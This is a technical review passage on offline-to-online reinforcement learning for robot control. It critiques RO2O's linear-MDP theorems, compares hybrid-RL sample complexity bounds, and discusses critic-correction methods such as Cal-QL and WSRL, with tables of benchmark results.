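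Adroit's hand tasks, where almost everything depends on contact, are a harder test. On the expert data, RORL has the highest score of the eight methods compared for hammering (132.2) and opening a door (104.9), but for moving a ball it scores 47.8, against 95.0 for CQL and 84.5 for PBRL. On the "cloned" data for turning a pen, RORL scores 35.7 and PBRL scores 74.9. PBRL is nearly the same as RORL without the smoothing, so the smoothing may explain these two deficits. But the methods also differ in other settings, and no ablation on these tasks isolates the smoothness terms.

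A team with a simulator can test the assumption before relying on it. The team can start the robot from a logged state and from a perturbed copy of that state, apply the same action in both, let the pretrained policy continue, and compare the returns. If the returns often differ greatly, the radius is too big or the observation lacks information the policy needs.

### Tuning and cost

RO2O is sensitive to the weight on policy smoothing, and RORL's settings suggest how widely a good value can vary. For RORL, Yang and colleagues used 1.0 on Walker2d, 0.1 on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 0.01 on Adroit's small "human" datasets. A hundredfold range is hard to search for a team that can't try several values on the real robot. Starting low is safer for a task with many contacts, because too little smoothing leaves an ordinary ensemble method, while too much may prevent the policy from reacting in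 time.

RO2O takes 21.8 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 5 to 16 for the baselines that Wen and colleagues timed. That is slightly over the warehouse robot's budget of 20 seconds, so the learner would finish the full 250,000 steps about seven and a half minutes late.

Yang and colleagues recommend setting the critic-smoothing weight to zero when compute is limited. Critic smoothing was the slowest of RORL's added components, because every perturbed state has to pass through all ten critics, and it contributed least to robustness on Walker2d. Drawing fewer perturbed states also saves memory but loses some robustness. The OOD penalty should stay on during pretraining unless the ensemble is already pessimistic enough without it, as on HalfCheetah.

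During warm-up, a team can also check whether the policy and critics are smooth beyond the logged data. It can perturb the observation at each newly visited state by the training radius, measure how much the policy's action and the critics' values change, and compare these changes with those at logged states. If the changes are much larger at the new states, the training terms have smoothed the networks only around the logged data.

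## What the bounds in linear MDPs guarantee

Wen and colleagues support RO2O with two theorems about the suboptimality gap, which is the optimal policy's expected return minus the learned policy's. Theorem 1 implies that smoothing reduces the critic's uncertainty, and Theorem 2 implies that online data then lower an upper bound on the gap. The proofs apply to linear MDPs, a class of problems in which learning a critic reduces to linear regression and the uncertainty has an exact formula. They don't cover the neural networks that RO2O trains.

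### Regression in place of a neural network

In a linear MDP, a known function $\phi$ turns each state-action pair into a list of $d$ numbers, its features. The expected reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in those features. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write this as

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s')\rangle, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_h(s,a)] = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle,$$

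where $\mu_h$ and $\theta_h$ are unknown. A run lasts $H$ steps, $h$ is the number of the step, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count in full.

This condition can fail even if the robot's next posture depends linearly on its present posture and torques, because the whole probability distribution over next postures has to be a combination of the same $d$ building blocks. Tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions, always meet the condition. Each state-action pair can have its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others (a "one-hot" encoding), so $d$ is the number of pairs.

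In exchange, every policy's Q-function is linear too, with $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w$. Least-squares value iteration finds the weights by working backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it takes each of the $K$ logged transitions, computes the target $y_i = r_i + \hat V_{h+1}(s'_i)$, and solves a regression:

$$\hat w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi_i\, y_i, \qquad \Lambda_h = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi_i\phi_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

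The matrix $\Lambda_h$, the feature covariance, records how much data the log holds in each direction of feature space. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps it invertible. The uncertainty of the estimate at a pair is the width

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

In a tabular problem with negligible $\lambda$, the width for a state-action pair is $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the log. A pair with 100 visits has a width of $0.1\beta$, and one with four visits has a width of $0.5\beta$.

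Features let data about one action inform the estimate for another. Suppose there are two features, and the log holds 100 examples with features $(1,0)$ and 100 with $(0,1)$. The width for a kick with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ is then $0.1\beta$, even though the robot never tried it. If the log held only four examples with $(0,1)$, the width would be $0.40\beta$.

### Why only the optimal policy's path matters

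Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts the width from every estimate and picks the action with the highest result. It sets $\hat Q_h = \phi^\top\hat w_h - \Gamma_h$, clipped to the range of possible returns. With $\lambda = 1$ and

$$\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$$

for some constant $c$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that it learns satisfies, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

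$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h].$$

The expectation runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits. Holes in the log elsewhere don't affect the bound.

To see why, let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the correct one-step target at a pair, computed with the algorithm's own next-step values, minus the estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. For a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, Jin and colleagues show that

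$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h].$$

The regression error is at most $\Gamma_h$, and the algorithm has subtracted $\Gamma_h$, so $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. The sum of $\iota_h$ over the learned policy's path therefore cannot increase the gap. The gap is at most the sum over the optimal path, which is at most twice the sum of $\Gamma_h$ along that path.

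Without the subtraction, errors on the learned policy's own path can greatly reduce its return, because training selects that path partly for being overestimated. Suppose the robot's log contains 100 runs of one good gait, worth 1, and a single run of each of 20 bad gaits, worth 0. Every recorded return has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one bad gait has a higher average recorded return than the good one is about 96%. With $\beta = 3$, pessimism subtracts 0.3 from the good gait's estimate and 3 from each bad gait's, and the chance that a bad gait ranks first falls to about 0.2%.

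No offline algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a linear MDP and a log for which the gap, divided by the sum in the bound with $\beta$ removed from the widths, is in expectation at least a positive constant. Their upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of order $\beta$, so it has the right dependence on coverage but perhaps not on $d$ and $H$.

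The bound is too loose to certify a particular robot's performance. With $d = 10$, $H = 100$, $\xi = 0.05$, $c = 1$ and a log of a million runs along a single optimal path, the guaranteed gap is about 988, although the highest possible return is 100. Reducing the gap to 1 would take roughly a trillion runs. The formula does show how the bound shrinks with data (four times the data on the optimal path halves it), and it can be used to compare how well a log covers different state-action pairs.

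Its main assumption about the data is only that the rewards and next states come from the same MDP in which the policy will act. The actions can come from any source, including a learning algorithm that changes its policy as it collects data. The same analysis can therefore apply to a log with live data added, as Theorem 2 requires. It would not apply if one of the robot's motors had worn down since the log was made.

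### From widths to ensembles

RO2O computes no widths. It uses the disagreement of ten critics, and Wen and colleagues connect the two with a lemma from the earlier work on PBRL. Suppose the regression targets have Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the weights have a standard normal prior. With $\lambda = 1$, the posterior distribution of the weights is $\mathcal{N}(\hat w, \Lambda^{-1})$, so the variance of the value at a pair is

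$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\phi(s,a)^\top w\big] = \phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a).$$

The standard deviation across critics would then equal $\Gamma/\beta$, provided that each critic were an independent draw from this posterior.

Real critics don't meet this condition, and their spread can have the right shape but the wrong scale, as in the earlier linear example. The multiplier is also much smaller. Taking the minimum of ten critics is like subtracting 1.54 standard deviations from their mean, whereas the proof's $\beta$ in the example above is about 4,900. Part of the difference comes from units, since targets can be as large as $H$ while the lemma assumes noise of size 1, but dividing $\beta$ by $H$ still leaves about 49. RO2O's penalty therefore resembles the one in the proof but is far too small for the proof's guarantee to apply.

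### How smoothing enters the covariance

When the critic is linear, RO2O's three losses combine into a single regression. Each logged transition adds $\phi\phi^\top$ to the covariance, as before. Each OOD sample adds a term of the same form. The smoothness loss penalises $(w^\top\delta)^2$, where $\delta = \phi(\hat s,a) - \phi(s,a)$ is the change in features when the state moves from $s$ to $\hat s$, so it adds $\delta\delta^\top$, averaged over the perturbed copies of each state. The total is

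$$\tilde\Lambda = \Lambda_{\text{in}} + \Lambda_{\text{ood}} + \Lambda_{\text{smooth}}.$$

Adding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to $\Lambda$ can't increase $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ for any $\phi$, and adding one whose eigenvalues are all positive reduces it for every nonzero $\phi$. Wen and colleagues argue that the eigenvalues of $\Lambda_{\text{smooth}}$ are all positive, given enough perturbed samples and a feature map whose Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) has full rank. This leads to Theorem 1, which states that the width is strictly smaller with smoothing than without it at every state-action pair.

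But the theorem counts invented data as observed. Ten OOD samples at a state-action pair the robot never tried would reduce its width to $0.32\beta$, although nobody has measured a reward there. The smoothness term likewise reflects an assumption that two states have similar values.

### One action and two states

Suppose there is one action and two states with one-hot features. The log contains the first state 100 times and the second never, and there are no OOD samples. Smoothing links the two states with total weight $k$. Leaving out $\lambda I$, as Wen and colleagues do, the covariance and its inverse are

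$$\tilde\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}100+k & -k\\ -k & k\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde\Lambda^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{100} & \tfrac{1}{100}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{100} & \tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without smoothing, the unseen state's width is infinite. With smoothing it is

$$\beta\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{k}},$$

which is $0.14\beta$ at $k = 100$. That would be the total if each of the 100 logged visits contributed a weight of 1, as the theory assumes. Scaling $k$ by RO2O's actual loss weight of 0.0001 gives 0.01 and a width of about $10\beta$. This is only indicative, because a neural network doesn't have one-hot features, but it suggests that the effect in practice could be tiny.

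The infinite starting width also makes smoothing look more powerful than it is. Jin and colleagues keep $\lambda = 1$, which limits the unseen state's width to $\beta$ before smoothing. Smoothing with $k = 100$ still reduces this to $0.14\beta$, but $k = 0.01$ reduces it only to $0.995\beta$.

The estimate itself is a bigger problem. With no data at the unseen state, the smoothness term makes the regression assign it exactly the first state's value, whatever $k$ is. In the loading dock example from the discussion of smoothing, the first state is worth 10 and the state past the edge is worth −50, but the critic assigns 10 to both. At $k = 100$, the width is $0.14\beta$ and the estimate for the state past the edge is wrong by 60, so the interval contains the true value only if $\beta$ is at least 424.

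This kind of error has a general limit. If $w^*$ denotes the true weights, smoothing shifts the estimate at a pair by at most

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top\tilde\Lambda^{-1}\phi}\;\sqrt{w^{*\top}\Lambda_{\text{smooth}}\,w^*}.$$

The second factor measures how much the true value changes across the perturbations. For the dock it is $60\sqrt{k}$, and $\beta$ would have to increase by that amount for the interval to be valid. This would add $60\sqrt{1 + k/100}$ to the width, which is never less than 60. Theorem 1 compares widths with the same $\beta$ on both sides, so it shows that smoothing reduces real uncertainty only where the true values are already smooth.

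### Gaps in the proof of Theorem 1

The lemma on which Theorem 1 depends also doesn't apply to the two-state example. With one-hot features, every $\delta$ has one entry of 1 and one of −1. Raising all the values by the same amount leaves every difference unchanged and adds no penalty, so $\Lambda_{\text{smooth}}$ has a zero eigenvalue, which violates the lemma's condition. Yet Wen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with this same tabular case and conclude that every unseen pair has a width of at most $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ here is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_{\text{smooth}}$.

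Without OOD samples, an unseen state-action pair in a tabular problem gets a finite width only if a chain of perturbations links it to a pair with data. RO2O perturbs states in its data and keeps the logged action, so the chain has only one link, and the unseen state must lie inside the small ball around a logged state where the old controller took the same action. Smoothing doesn't change the width of any other unseen pair. It also doesn't strictly reduce every width, since the first state's width stays at $0.1\beta$.

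The illustration also contradicts the proof's assumption that the covariance is invertible without smoothing. Under that assumption every width is finite, but the illustration has an infinite width. A weaker version of the theorem still holds, namely that smoothing never increases a width when the covariance is invertible.

The lemma is more plausible with continuous features, but its proof still relies on a strong condition, that the perturbations of one logged state alone span all $d$ feature directions. With 256 network features, small perturbations of one Walker2d state span only about 17 directions, one for each state coordinate, because the features change almost linearly over such short distances. Perturbations of different logged states may span different directions, so the sum over the log could still have full rank.

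The weighted sum of $\delta\delta^\top$ over the logged states, where $\delta$ is the change in features caused by a perturbation, would probably have very small eigenvalues. A perturbation of radius 0.01 changes the features by about 0.01 if their slopes are around 1, so the entries of $\delta\delta^\top$ are about 0.0001. With a loss weight of 0.0001, a million logged states contribute at most about 0.01 in any direction, whereas a single real observation can contribute 1.

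Theorem 1 also covers only the critic's smoothness loss. The analysis does not include the policy-smoothing term, to which RO2O's performance is much more sensitive.

### What online data add

Theorem 2 extends the covariance with the data from fine-tuning. Since the new terms have no negative eigenvalues, the widths can't grow, and Wen and colleagues conclude that

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{online}})\big] \;\le\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(\mathcal{D})\big],$$

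where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the log together with the OOD and perturbed samples built from it. (Jin and colleagues' bound has a factor of 2 that is missing here.)

The second inequality holds for any added data, with or without smoothing, as long as $\beta$ stays fixed. It would hold for a thousand recordings of the robot lying on its back, but these wouldn't lower the bound if the optimal policy never visits that posture and shares no features with it. Adding runs also slowly increases $\beta$. In the earlier example, going from a thousand runs to a million raises it by 18%, so the bound gets worse if none of the extra runs help cover the optimal path.

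The upper bound on a policy's gap from optimal can fall even as performance drops. For example, the bound could fall from 60 to 50 as live data arrive while the true gap rises from 10 to 40. The theorem also describes the policy that pessimistic value iteration would compute from the complete dataset, not the policies that a neural network passes through during its first few thousand gradient steps, when most drops happen.

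RO2O's stable fine-tuning is consistent with Wen and colleagues' theory, as they say, but the theory doesn't predict it. They also take Theorem 2 to be verified by a plot in which the online states have higher rewards than the logged ones. The plot shows that the agent found better states, but it doesn't test the theorem's inequality about widths along the optimal path.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm keeps the logged data, whereas the implementation discards them when fine-tuning starts. Consider a pair with 100 visits in the log and four online. If both sets of data count, its width falls from $0.1\beta$ to $0.098\beta$. If only the online visits count, it rises to $0.5\beta$. A pretrained network's weights retain some of what they learned from the log, so this exaggerates the loss, but Theorem 2 has no term for that memory. (Whether to keep replaying the log is partly a practical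 question, with evidence of its own.)

### How many live episodes learning takes

Theorem 2 doesn't determine which data the robot will collect. A pessimistic policy may keep avoiding the uncovered part of the optimal path, and then the bound never improves. Work on hybrid RL, which combines a log with live exploration, addresses this by analysing how algorithms choose their data and how many episodes they need before the gap is at most $\epsilon$.

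Many of these results measure a log's quality by its single-policy concentrability coefficient,

$$C^* = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ visits the pair at step $h$, and $\mu$ is the behaviour policy. If the best gait uses a certain long stride in half of all runs and the old controller used it in 5%, $C^*$ is at least 10. If the old controller never used it, $C^*$ is infinite.

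Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, studied tabular problems in which the learner can run a reference policy $\mu$ as often as it likes. One option is to run only $\mu$ and apply a pessimistic offline algorithm to the results, which takes about $H^3SC^*/\epsilon^2$ episodes for $S$ states. Another is to ignore $\mu$ and explore from scratch, which takes about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ for $A$ actions. They then proved that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

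$$\frac{H^3 S\,\min\{C^*, A\}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes on some problem. In the worst case, therefore, no clever mixture of the two options improves on the better one by more than constants and logarithms.

The proof uses problems in which the best action is always among the first few, and $\mu$ chooses among those few at random. The learner can rule out the other actions immediately, but it still has to test each of the first few.

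Mixing does help when the reference policy is good for only part of a run. If $\mu$ covers the optimal policy up to step $h_*$, with coefficient $C$, Xie and colleagues explore the later steps first and then learn the earlier ones offline. This takes about

$$\frac{H^2h_*SC + (H-h_*)^3SAC^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. With 100 steps, 20 actions, $h_* = 90$ and $C = 2$, that is roughly a tenth of what exploration from scratch needs. Choosing random actions in the last ten steps and learning everything offline could raise the concentrability coefficient by a factor of $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

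Xie and colleagues charge for every episode, including those that $\mu$ generates. The warehouse operators already have their log, so only live episodes cost them anything. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case for linear MDPs. For each step $h$, they ask how well the log would cover the relevant policies after $T$ additional live episodes:

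$$C_{\text{o2o}}^h(T) = \min_{\Lambda}\,\max_{\pi}\; \frac{\phi_{\pi,h}^\top\,(T\Lambda+\Lambda_{\text{off}}^h)^{-1}\,\phi_{\pi,h}}{\max\{(V^*-V^\pi)^2,\,\epsilon^2\}}.$$

Here $\phi_{\pi,h}$ is policy $\pi$'s average feature vector at step $h$, $\Lambda_{\text{off}}^h$ is the covariance of the logged data, and $\Lambda$ is the average covariance from the best possible exploration. The numerator is proportional to a squared width. The denominator allows a larger width for a bad policy, because a rough estimate is enough to reject it.

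The number of live episodes required is the sum, over steps, of the smallest $T$ that brings this quantity below a threshold. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm, FTPedel, achieves this number, apart from a smaller term of order $\epsilon^{-8/5}$. Their lower bound matches it up to factors of $H$ and logarithms. FTPedel starts with a large set of policies and explores only directions that the log covers poorly and that are relevant to the policies still in the set. It then discards policies that are clearly worse, halves its tolerance, and repeats.

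They also construct a problem where using both sources of data works better than using either alone. The agent moves from a starting state to one of two others. In one, the log already has enough samples to distinguish two actions with similar values. In the other, a few tries would reveal the best action, but the log covers only one of the three actions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and constants ignored, a learner with only the log ends up with a return about 0.1 below optimal. A learner without the log needs about 10,000 episodes, while FTPedel, which uses both, needs about 1,600.

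This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, whose lower bound treats reference data as costly and looks at the worst problem with a given $C^*$.

FTPedel can't run on a real robot, because the number of policies it has to list grows exponentially with $d$ and $H$. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a far simpler algorithm, Hy-Q. It repeatedly fits a Q-function to the log and all live data together, then acts greedily on the result, without a pessimistic penalty or an exploration bonus. Live data correct the overestimates that the greedy policy acts on, and the log supplies good behaviour that random exploration might never discover. Hy-Q is also practical with neural networks. With a log of 100,000 transitions, it learned nearly ten times as fast on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, as an online method designed for the game.

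Hy-Q's guarantee requires the log to cover a good policy. The number of episodes in the bound grows as $\max\{(C^*)^2, 1\}$, so poor coverage can make the bound worse than that for exploration from scratch, and better coverage doesn't improve it once $C^*$ falls to 1. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano calculate that when $d > H$, FTPedel's worst case without any log needs fewer episodes, by a factor of $d/H$, than Hy-Q's guarantee with unlimited logged data.

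Tan, Fan and Wei (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs*, remove the requirement that the log cover a good policy. Their analysis divides the state-action pairs into a part that the log covers well and a remainder whose features span only $d_{\text{on}}$ dimensions. With $N_{\text{off}}$ logged and $N_{\text{on}}$ live episodes, their algorithm HYRULE reaches a gap of about

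$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{off}}^2\,dH^3}{N_{\text{off}}}} + \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{on}}\,dH^3}{N_{\text{on}}}},$$

where $c_{\text{off}}$ is larger the more thinly the log covers its own part. HYRULE doesn't need to know the division, and the bound holds for the best one. If a large log covers all but 10 of 100 dimensions, the number of live episodes needed falls to about a tenth.

The following table leaves out constants and logarithms.

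| Work | Problems | What the data must cover | Episodes for a gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Tabular | The optimal policy | $H^3S\min\{C^*,A\}/\epsilon^2$, including runs of the reference policy |
| Wagenmaker and Pacchiano | Linear | Nothing, but live exploration must be able to reach every feature direction | At worst $d^2H^6/\epsilon^2$ live, plus the smaller term |
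| Song and colleagues | More general; rate for linear | A good policy | $\max\{(C^*)^2,1\}\,d^3H^5/\epsilon^2$ live |
| Tan and colleagues, HYRULE | Linear | Nothing | $d_{\text{on}}dH^3/\epsilon^2$ live, with a large enough log |

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give the rate for Hy-Q with a factor of $d^3H^5$. Tan and colleagues give a bound that implies $d^2H^6$ instead, so only the dependence on $C^*$ and $\epsilon$ is certain.

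These rates often hold only at impractically large sample sizes. The $H^3$ rate of Xie and colleagues' offline method holds for $\epsilon$ below $H^{-2.5}$. With 100 steps, that is a gap of less than 0.00001 on returns of up to 100. HYRULE's bound holds only when both the log and the live data contain on the order of $d^{13}H^{14}$ episodes. With two features and ten steps, that is about $8 \times 10^{17}$ episodes, which would take the warehouse robot about five billion years to collect at 50 actions a second.

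### Having a good policy and knowing it

Jin and colleagues' bound is hard to use in practice because it depends on the widths along the optimal policy's path, which is unknown. A pessimistic algorithm can therefore return a near-optimal policy without anyone being able to tell that it is near-optimal. Better constants in the bound wouldn't fix this.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano call such learning unverifiable. In their example, one action is worth 1 and the others are worth $1-3\epsilon$, and the log contains many samples of the best action and none of the rest. A pessimistic algorithm picks the best action straight away. But to guarantee that this choice is within $\epsilon$ of the best, with failure probability at most $\delta$, any algorithm must try every other action on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ times. For 20 gaits, with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and constants ignored,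 that is about 23,000 trials of the 19 worse gaits.

Worse policies take fewer episodes to reject. If a policy's true gap is larger than $\epsilon$, the number of episodes needed to check it depends on that gap instead of $\epsilon$. When the $1/\epsilon^2$ term dominates, rejecting a policy with a gap of 0.2 takes about a sixteenth of the episodes needed for a tolerance of 0.05. A team that only wants to know whether fine-tuning has made its robot worse doesn't need to verify optimality. It can compare the measured returns of the current and pretrained policies.

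### Counting the losses along the way

Most of these results concern the final policy and don't limit how badly the robot performs while learning. Tan and colleagues make the choice between a good final policy and good performance during learning explicit by offering two algorithms. RAPPEL first explores without regard to reward, focusing on what the log covers poorly, and then runs a pessimistic offline algorithm on the old and new data together. It returns one fixed policy, and its bound is never worse than the bound for the log alone, by the same matrix argument as in Theorem 2. But the robot may fall constantly while exploring.

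HYRULE instead limits regret, the total shortfall from the optimal return over all live episodes. It starts an online algorithm with estimates from the log and chooses actions by optimistic values, which add a bonus for uncertainty where RO2O subtracts a penalty. For $N_{\text{on}}$ live episodes, the regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{off}}^2\,dH^3N_{\text{on}}^2}{N_{\text{off}}}} + \sqrt{d_{\text{on}}\,dH^3N_{\text{on}}}.$$

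Of these guarantees, the regret bound comes closest to limiting performance drops, because every bad episode adds to the total. It still doesn't compare the robot with its pretrained policy or restrict when the losses occur. If an episode's return is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, a regret bound of 100 allows the robot to fail to deliver its first 100 parcels.

More recently, Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, also relax the assumption that the log and the live robot share one environment. They study a related class of problems, in which the transition probabilities combine known models with unknown weights. Their algorithm improves on purely online learning when the log has good coverage or the mismatch between environments is small. Otherwise it ignores the log and matches online learning. They prove upper bounds on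 regret that specify when the log helps, and lower bounds that nearly match them.

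## Correcting the value estimates before the first online updates

Correcting the critic before using it to update the actor online can limit a performance drop. Published methods differ mainly in how much of the offline critic they keep.

### A floor under the values

CQL's penalty can push a value estimate far below any return the robot would actually get. Suppose the pretrained gait would return 60 from some posture, but the critic estimates 5. During fine-tuning, the robot tries a shuffle that returns 20, and the critic learns that value correctly. The actor then switches to the shuffle because 20 is higher than the critic's estimate for the pretrained gait, even though that gait would return 60.

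Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, add a floor to the penalty:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\, V^{\text{beh}}(s)\}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

$V^{\text{beh}}(s)$ is the behaviour policy's expected return from state $s$. Once $Q(s,a)$ falls below it, the maximum no longer depends on $Q$, so the penalty stops lowering $Q$. If the old controller earned 40 from that posture, the gait's estimate stays near 40 or above, and the shuffle's estimate can't exceed it.

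The floor protects only against actions worse than the old controller's. An action that returns 50 would still displace the gait that returns 60 if the gait's estimate were 40. The floor also can't raise a value that is already too low, so the TD loss has to do that. If the log contains random movements, $V^{\text{beh}}$ is so low that Cal-QL probably behaves much like CQL.

Cal-QL adds one line of code to CQL, but it needs an estimate of $V^{\text{beh}}$, usually the sum of discounted rewards that followed each state in the logged data. Zhou and colleagues left Cal-QL out of their locomotion tests because the logged runs don't reach a terminal state. A team with long unbroken runs can approximate the full sum by adding up the discounted rewards over the next 500 steps.

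Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on nine of the 11 fine-tuning tasks that Nakamoto and colleagues studied, but later reruns gave mixed results. Shin, Kim and colleagues ran it with ten seeds and 300,000 online steps in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It scored 73.7 and 72.9 on the two large AntMaze datasets, so the near-zero AntMaze scores that Wen and colleagues obtained for it look like a problem with their setup. It scored only about 10 on the random Hopper and Walker2d datasets, and about 0 on Adroit's four "cloned" datasets.

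### Warm-up with the frozen policy

Zhou and colleagues designed Warm-Start RL (WSRL) to prevent the downward spiral without keeping the logged data. It works with a policy and critic trained by any offline algorithm.

1. Load the pretrained networks and start with an empty replay buffer.
2. Let the frozen policy act for 5,000 steps and store the transitions, with no updates.
3. Continue with SAC, using ten critics, layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range) and no pessimistic penalty. Make four critic updates and one actor update per live step.

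The warm-up would take the warehouse robot 100 seconds. Data from the warm-up dominate the early updates, making up five-sixths of the buffer after 1,000 further steps but only a tenth after 45,000. The first TD targets are therefore mostly for states and actions close to those in the log, where pretraining lowered the values least.

Four updates per step may be less practical. At the speed An and colleagues measured for ordinary SAC, the learner would need about 86 seconds to make the updates for every 20 seconds of walking.

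On seven AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit tasks without the log, WSRL learned faster and reached a higher level than the alternatives, while CQL, IQL and Cal-QL failed. The closest rival was JSRL, which lets the frozen policy begin some episodes before the learner takes over. It matched WSRL on Adroit but was much worse on AntMaze and Kitchen. WSRL also did as well as or better than methods that kept the log. (Zhou and colleagues report these results as learning curves, not tables of scores.)

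When they removed the warm-up, performance fell or became much more variable in all three environments they tested. On the large AntMaze "play" task, values sank and the TD error on logged data grew. Further runs help to explain why:

| Start of the replay buffer | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random actions | Little better than no warm-up |
| 5,000 random transitions from the log | Similar on Adroit, slightly worse on Kitchen, much worse on AntMaze |
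| 1,000 steps of the frozen policy | Sometimes unstable, or a lower final level |
| 20,000 steps of the frozen policy | Slower improvement on Kitchen "mixed" |

So the benefit depends on having data from the states the pretrained policy visits, not just on having more data before the first update. Loading the whole log into the buffer also gave no advantage over warm-up.

The first comparison favours WSRL in one respect, because CQL, IQL and Cal-QL ran with their original settings, without WSRL's ten critics or layer normalisation. Zhou and colleagues later added both to the baselines. This helped greatly on AntMaze and little elsewhere, but WSRL stayed well ahead. Raising WSRL's update rate from four to 20 updates per step improved it only slightly. In the comparison with methods that keep the logged data, they also tested versions of those methods with ten critics and four updates per step.

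WSRL and RLPD, a competing method that learns from scratch on equal parts offline and online data, still differ in optimism on AntMaze. WSRL's TD target uses the highest of the ten critics' estimates, while RLPD's uses one critic picked at random. Given WSRL's choice, RO2O's description of a maximum over the ensemble on the same mazes seems less likely to be a misprint.

Warm-up can't make up for failed pretraining. On Adroit's ball-moving task, the pretrained policy scored near zero and WSRL never learned. On Kitchen "complete", Cal-QL's pretrained policy reached 15% and IQL's reached 71%, and WSRL did poorly when it started from Cal-QL's. These results are a reason to compare several pretrained policies before switching to online training, especially since WSRL performed about equally well on Kitchen with critics from CQL, IQL and Cal-QL.

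### Rebuilding the critic from the log

Luo and colleagues discard the offline critic's values and train new ones for the pretrained policy, without any live data. They first hold the policy fixed and train a critic on the log with ordinary SAC or TD3 targets. Since the actor doesn't move, it can't seek out the critic's overestimates. After many updates, the error is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma},$$

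where $\epsilon$ is the squared fitting error of each round and $C$ is the concentrability coefficient, here for the pretrained policy instead of the optimal one. A policy with $C = 9$ has three times the error bound of one with $C = 1$. The new values are thus least certain for policies that have moved furthest from the old controller.

These values may still rank other actions above the policy's own, which is why the return collapsed when Luo and colleagues used them directly. Their second step aligns the critic with the policy. Let $\dot a$ be the policy's most likely action in a state. Its value stays where it is, and every other action's value gets a cap:

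$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \min\left\{Q(s,a),\; Q(s,\dot a) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(\dot a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right\}.$$

Suppose the robot's usual stride has a value of 60, the critic estimates a kick at 75, and the policy gives the stride 100 times the probability density of the kick. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the correction lowers the kick's value to about 59.1, while an action estimated at 40 keeps that value. The kick is now just below the stride, so a few good online results could still raise its value above the stride's.

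TD3's policy doesn't assign probabilities to actions, so its version divides the value of $\dot a$ by a number slightly above 1. As printed, this rule works only for positive values. Dividing −10 by 1.04 raises it to about −9.6, which would allow $\dot a$ to rank first.

During online training, Luo and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the best policy found so far. They tested the whole procedure on 12 locomotion datasets with five seeds and 100,000 online steps.

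| Method | Average final score | Average gain over pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, CQL to SAC | 102.5 | 18.8 |
| Lee and colleagues' ensemble | 100.4 | 15.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, TD3+BC to TD3 | 97.6 | 14.2 |
| Yu and Zhang's alignment | 92.7 | 12.5 |
| Cal-QL | 91.6 | 9.4 |

The SAC version did less well on the large AntMaze datasets, where it went from 19.8 to 44.2 and from 24.2 to 40.2. PEX started higher and finished at 54.6 and 58.4.

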